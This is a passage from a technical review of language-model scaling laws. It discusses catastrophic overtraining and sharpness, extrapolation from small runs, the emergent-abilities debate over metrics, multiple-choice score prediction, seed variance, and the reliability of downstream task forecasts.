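Part of the effect may come from the learning rate schedule. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, link the effect to sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to checkpoints of existing models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose quickly once the learning rate fell. SmolLM3-3B checkpoints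 also began to lose more of their abilities in fine-tuning at that point.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, causes the harm, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues do not separate these two possible causes either, because the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, even though all the runs ended at a learning rate of zero.

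Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide stronger evidence by changing the pretraining method. For small changes to the parameters, the damage is roughly half the squared distance moved times the curvature of the loss in that direction, so halving the curvature should halve the damage. They pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters using sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each update from a nearby point where the loss is higher. This steers training towards regions where small changes do little harm, but it roughly doubles the computation required.

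Fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on computer code raised its pretraining loss by 0.5 when it had been pretrained on 192 billion tokens with the usual optimiser, and by 0.1 when it had been pretrained on the same number with the sharpness-aware one. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, models pretrained with the usual optimiser became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43. The sharpness-aware models did not start to become more fragile within the range tested. In a larger test, Watts and colleagues used the sharpness-aware optimiser only for a final 50 billion tokens on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. Fine-tuning on mathematics then caused 31 percent less forgetting.

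Higher learning rates and shorter decays also helped, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. For the 60-million-parameter model, decaying the learning rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5 percent, the shortest decay tested, gave the best results after fine-tuning. Developers who tune small runs for the lowest pretraining loss, as an accurate scaling law requires, may therefore make this problem worse. Better training can delay the harm, but these experiments do not show whether it can prevent it however much data is used.

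### When small runs predict large ones

Every test that uses small models in advance depends on those models resembling the large one. Lourie and colleagues checked this directly by fitting laws to small, thoroughly tuned runs. The laws extrapolated well to models with 268 million parameters, about 8 times larger than any in the fit, or a factor of 64 in compute with data growing in proportion. The way they counted parameters made little difference, but letting the learning rate decay cut the squared error by 98 percent.

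Tuning matters most for the smallest models because good settings are rarer there. Among randomly chosen combinations of settings, 7.9 percent came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1 percent did at 134 million. A single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so trying 256 combinations at the smallest size uses less than half a percent of that compute.

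Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, which seems to contradict these results, but the two groups measured different things. Lourie and colleagues counted how many settings came close to the best loss and gave larger models more data. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the loss over a fixed range of learning rates, including very high ones, and by default trained every model for the same number of steps. A large model could therefore have many good settings and still diverge badly outside them, so developers can't assume that a large run is safe just because it is easier to tune.

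Long extrapolations from small runs remained unreliable even when the scaling law was clearly visible. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data but had widely different loss floors, which determine the forecast far from the data.

This uncertainty can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise each layer's input (pre-norm) with transformers that normalise after adding each layer's output back to its input (post-norm). Pre-norm scaled better within the tested sizes. When each design had its own fitted floor, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and post-norm became better, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. They favoured pre-norm because it performed better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune. Other researchers had already reached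 the same conclusion by a slower method.

Lourie and colleagues recommend small-scale experiments for comparing models trained on the same data. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, so a design that reaches a given loss with less compute is usually better. This relationship doesn't hold when the data changes, so a model with a lower loss may not be more capable.

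## Task performance and the dispute over emergent abilities

A scaling law for loss can keep holding while predictions of task performance fail, even when every model trains on the same data. The loss averages over all the tokens in a text, and a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on those tokens, and learning to add perfectly brings it to zero. This lowers the average loss by only 0.00023, which is about 0.01 percent of a loss of 2 and far less than the usual difference between repeated runs.

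Developers therefore need to predict both the loss that a planned model will reach and the score, or downstream metric, that a model with that loss will get on a task. The prediction of the score can fail at a different scale for every task, much as the nucleon's mass and its axial coupling had different breakdown scales within one effective theory.

### Abilities that smaller models did not show

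In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers as one example of an emergent ability. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training FLOPs, where the score jumped. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOPs.

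Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat random guessing without that change, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs of training compute.

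PaLM used nearly nine times as much compute as its next smaller version, so a gradual rise in performance between the two would also have looked like a jump. Wei and colleagues add that better data or training can lower the scale at which an ability appears. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it only at around 100 billion. Another group soon obtained the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

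Wei and colleagues also suspected that some jumps came from the scoring. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell with scale while the scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict when the scores would rise, and they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answers that could be partly right.

### How a metric can create a jump

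Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the sudden jumps in performance called emergent abilities result from the researcher's choice of metric. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10. Its score therefore rises only from 0.1 to 0.6 percent as p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, but from 11 to 35 percent as p goes from 0.8 to 0.9. At p = 0.99, the score is 90 percent.

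The table shows a made-up family of models whose loss on answer tokens halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which is an exact power law with an exponent of 0.30.

| Compute | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
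| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The fourth column barely changes at first and then rises steeply, but the last column improves steadily from the first row.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. A developer would need about 9,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it answer at least one correctly.

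Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, instead of the share of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the original metric but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts, although they acknowledge that the tokens in an answer are not really independent.

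"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. It looked for possible jumps using a score that divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. Five equal steps of 10 points give a score of 5, while four steps of 1 point and one of 46 give 50. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a separate list that a researcher had labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option is the most probable one.

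These results explain why many curves look sharp, but a developer also needs to know whether the curves could have been predicted from small models. Those in the table could have been, by fitting a power law to the loss on the answer tokens and converting the predicted loss into a score. However, the conversion magnifies errors. If the law predicts a loss of 0.10 and the true loss is 0.12, the developer will expect a score of 37 percent and get 30 percent.

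The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer metric shows it improving smoothly. The answer makes little difference to a forecast, because a smooth curve helps only if it starts rising in models small enough to train beforehand, and on some tasks it does not.

### Thresholds that remain with continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. Models of different sizes scored nearly the same when they had the same loss.

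On eight tasks, the scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Another 28 models, each with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

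Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to check whether the metric was responsible for the flat stretch followed by a rise. The probability that the model gave to the correct answer showed the same pattern. The second measure was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this does not show that the model was learning the task.

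A model's Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. Suppose a model has no information about which of four options is correct, and gives 70 percent to one at random and 10 percent to each of the others. Its average score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it becomes less confident and gives each option 25 percent, its score improves to 0.75, the best possible average without information about the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. A smooth curve on this metric is therefore weaker evidence of gradual learning than it appears, though their arithmetic results do not depend on the Brier score.

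Du and colleagues did not apply continuous measures to the mathematics problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch in those scores. The scores climbed gradually, without a sharp jump, once the loss fell below 2.2. They found that an ability can improve gradually and still be unpredictable from small models.

In the worked example from the first section, the three small runs reached losses of 3.03, 2.62 and 2.35. If the same threshold of 2.2 applied to those models, all three would score at chance. The scaling law predicts a loss of 2.2 at about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, 6.5 times the compute of the largest small run. This is only an illustration, because losses on different text are not comparable. If the law were accurate to 1 percent in loss, a developer who knew the threshold could predict the compute needed to cross it to within about 40 percent. But the developer could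 not tell from the small runs that the threshold exists.

Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing model designs by their loss, which avoids this problem because it does not require knowing what either model will be able to do.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many of the disputed tasks are multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. For each question, the calculation has four steps:

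1. Measure the model's loss on the correct option.
2. Convert the loss into a probability. At this point the correct option competes with everything else the model could have written.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that these add up to 1.
4. Mark the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability.

They applied each step to five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first two steps. Only about 40 percent did after the third step, and fewer still after the fourth.

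The third step weakens the relationship between loss and accuracy because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40 percent answers correctly if it splits the other 60 percent evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 60 percent on one of them. The made-up example below shows how a larger model can have a lower loss but do worse on the question.

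| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Correct option's share of the listed options | 50% | 40% |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

Using more questions does not make these effects cancel, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability on each question. The Brier score did not restore the link with compute either, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A continuous score can therefore be hard to extrapolate even when it removes an artificial jump. This qualifies the 2023 paper by the same first author, which recommended the Brier score as a smoother metric.

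Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew, so this approach might work. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers did not try to extrapolate them.

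### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Differences between random seeds can also cause jumps, but most scaling curves hide them because they contain only one run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing.

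To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose that successful runs score 80 percent, failed runs score zero, and larger models succeed more often.

| Relative model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The average rises steadily, but a developer with one run per size will probably see a jump. In the addition task, Zhao and colleagues also found that the most common score jumped as the models grew, while the average and the share of successful runs increased much more gradually. An average over many runs, like the one in the four-digit addition test described earlier, can therefore be smooth even if no single run improves smoothly.

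Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure. They still found two clusters, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

Because repeating the whole of pretraining was too expensive for language models, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, some runs still failed, while others reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher. The larger model did so consistently with only 10 percent MMLU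 data.

This experiment shows that the ability to answer in a multiple-choice format can depend on the seed. It is weaker evidence about the knowledge MMLU is meant to test, because the continued training was too limited to recover the original models' scores. The flat stretch that Du and colleagues found on MMLU might also be due to models not yet having learned the format. However, they found steady improvement on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, and suspected that the results differed because MMLU is harder.

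The results suggest an early test for tasks that small models can occasionally learn. A developer could train many small models with different seeds and look for rare successes. In the addition experiments, the first successes appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. If one run in ten succeeds, 22 runs give a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

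Some reversals may have the same cause. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over certain ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also argues that some sudden changes are real. It found simultaneous jumps in several continuous quantities, including word length and measures of vocabulary. These quantities describe text, so the jumps do not show that a useful ability appeared at the same point. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

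### How often task scores follow a simple law

Two papers reached nearly opposite conclusions from the same set of task scores. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They first predicted each model's loss L from its compute and its number of tokens per parameter. They then converted the loss into an average error rate on tasks, using

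Error = ε − k e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. The table shows how far the predictions for the largest model were from its actual error rates, as a percentage of those rates. The prediction used 20 times less compute than the model itself.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
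| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The average was highly predictable, and most of the individual tasks were not.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, separately examined all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They found that only 18, or 39 percent, closely followed a linear law after a simple transformation of the loss. As the loss fell, scores on the other tasks got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear law, showed no trend, or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve.

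The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This sensibly avoided measuring noise but also removed every ability that had not yet appeared at that size. OpenAI similarly left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast of GPT-4's programming score. Gadre and colleagues note that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results. A task on which every model guesses is easy to include in an average because its score hardly changes, but a forecast based on those models would miss its later rise.

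Averaging explains much of the rest, because if the errors on 17 tasks were independent and each about 20 percent, the error on the average would be about 5 percent. The much smaller errors in the last column are probably partly luck. The same method was off by 3.6 percent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The forecast also depended heavily on the largest model used in the fit, which accounted for almost 90 percent of the fit's total compute. Without that model, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

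A good prediction of the average score across tasks is useful for comparing training recipes, but it can miss a large change in a single ability. If the score on one of 17 tasks jumps from 25 to 75 percent, the average rises by only about 3 points.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that small changes in the setup could change the trend. They compared the results with those of another group that had trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one set of results and followed a clean scaling law in the other. The two groups had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

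The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 when both had the same loss on C4 text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 did better at the same loss. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so models trained on it probably reach a low loss on code without becoming correspondingly better at conversation.

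The 39 percent figure describes one group's tasks and fairly small models, and it measures how well a law fits rather than how well it extrapolates, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Over a wider range of models, some of the irregular tasks might follow a clear trend, and some of the regular ones might stop following theirs. Still, developers should check each task, in the same format and with the same validation text they plan to use, before assuming that it follows a simple law.

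### Looking for an ability before it appears

For tasks with long answers, the easiest early test is to measure the probability that small models assign to the complete correct answer. This works for the kind of jump that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described, because the probability rises while the score is still zero. It does not predict the jump on tasks like MMLU in the experiments by Du and colleagues, where the probability of the correct answer stayed flat along with the score.

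Fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an ability in models that otherwise perform at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of task data and found that with more data, scores rose above chance at a smaller scale. They extrapolated this shift back towards no fine-tuning to estimate the scale at which a model would show the ability from a few examples in its prompt. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have it.

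The Qwen experiments are consistent with this, since extra MMLU data had much the same effect as a larger model. But a factor of four is small compared with the factors of several hundred over which scaling laws for loss have worked. A small model may also learn something from fine-tuning that a larger one would not learn from pretraining, so a positive result does not guarantee that the ability will appear from pretraining alone.

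Hu and colleagues instead used many earlier training runs to train NeuNeu, the network described earlier that predicts the rest of a run from its first fifth. NeuNeu correctly predicted which model configurations would finish with higher scores 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for logistic curves. The logistic curves and the broken power laws had errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

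Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the network with only past accuracy as input and another that used both past accuracy and the average loss. The version with the average loss did worse than the accuracy-only version on eight of ten groups of tasks. The full version, which used the probabilities of individual tokens, did better than both on all ten. Averaging the loss can therefore discard information about ability that the individual token probabilities contain.

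NeuNeu is best at predicting behavior that similar models showed in its training data. Even its zero-shot tests used tasks for which scores already existed, so they do not establish whether it can predict an ability that none of those models had.

### Forecasts that are too low

Most of the failures in earlier sections make forecasts too optimistic, because the large model's loss turns out higher than predicted. Forecasts of ability can easily be too pessimistic. Anyone who extends a flat stretch of chance-level scores will predict that larger models will also perform at chance, as happened with Word in Context before PaLM scored above chance. Wei and colleagues noted that the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were still at chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and suggested that new abilities were most likely to appear on these tasks.

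Forecasts of progress over time have also been too low. In a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group organised in 2021, forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by mid-2022. The best score by then was 50.3 percent.

This was a forecast over time, not a fitted scaling law. It depended on how quickly companies would increase compute, improve their training methods and find better ways to use their models, so its failure does not show that any relation between compute and loss stopped holding.
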